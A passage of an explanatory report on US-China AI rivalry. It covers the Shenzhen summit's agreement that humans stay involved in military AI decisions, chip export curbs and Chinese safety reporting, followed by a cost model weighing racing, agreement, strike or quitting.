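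The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's official account had a single line on the subject, calling for more coordination and for AI to stay "always under human control". According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), the two leaders still differed on regulation, which Trump warned could hamper innovation.

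The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the most specific result. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, calls this the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. The agreement would at least lower the chance of an accidental war if both armies kept to it.

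None of these steps would reduce the cost of competing. The incident channel and the rule on military decisions leave both countries free to spend as much as they like on chips and research. American policy also runs counter to the bargain that Stafford and Trager describe. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent argues that American companies have to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

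The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Meanwhile, Chinese companies have begun to take more care without a treaty. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, which found that only 3.6 per cent came with a safety report from the developer. More recently, Tencent published an 81-page report with outside tests of its latest model, and Moonshot reduced its newest model's ability to help with cyberattacks. If each side sees the other taking precautions, it has less reason to think that its own caution will make it lose the race.

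### How a heavier burden changes the choice

A rising cost makes racing less attractive, but which alternative it favours depends on how much of that cost each one would remove. Suppose an agreement would cost 10 to negotiate and monitor and would save half of what the state would otherwise spend on racing. A strike would cost 30 and have a 60 per cent chance of ending the race, and if it failed, the state would still have to pay for the race. Quitting would cost a fixed amount that depends on how bad the state thinks losing would be.

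| Total cost of racing on | Cost with an agreement | Expected cost with a strike | Cheapest option if quitting costs 80 | Cheapest option if quitting costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 34 | Race on | Race on |
| 40 | 30 | 46 | Agreement | Agreement |
| 120 | 70 | 78 | Agreement | Agreement |
| 300 | 160 | 150 | Quit | Strike |

A moderate burden of racing favours an agreement. A very heavy burden favours quitting if the state can accept second place, and attacking its rival if it cannot. A state that would otherwise quit may therefore attack under the same burden if it believes the winner takes everything.

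Better monitoring would change the result. If an agreement saved 60 per cent of the cost instead of half, it would be cheaper than a strike at every level of spending. An agreement that banned the most expensive work, such as training runs above a certain size, would save far more than one that covered only military uses. But it would be harder to check, because each side would have to know what the other's computers were doing.

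A government can order a strike alone, but an agreement needs its rival's consent. If both find the race equally expensive, both have a reason to negotiate. If only one is struggling, its rival may prefer to wait for it to drop out, and the struggling government may have to offer large concessions to get any deal. It also has good reason to hide the strain, since its rival might respond by holding out for better terms or preparing for an attack. At present the race does not cost either country enough to bring its government close to this point.
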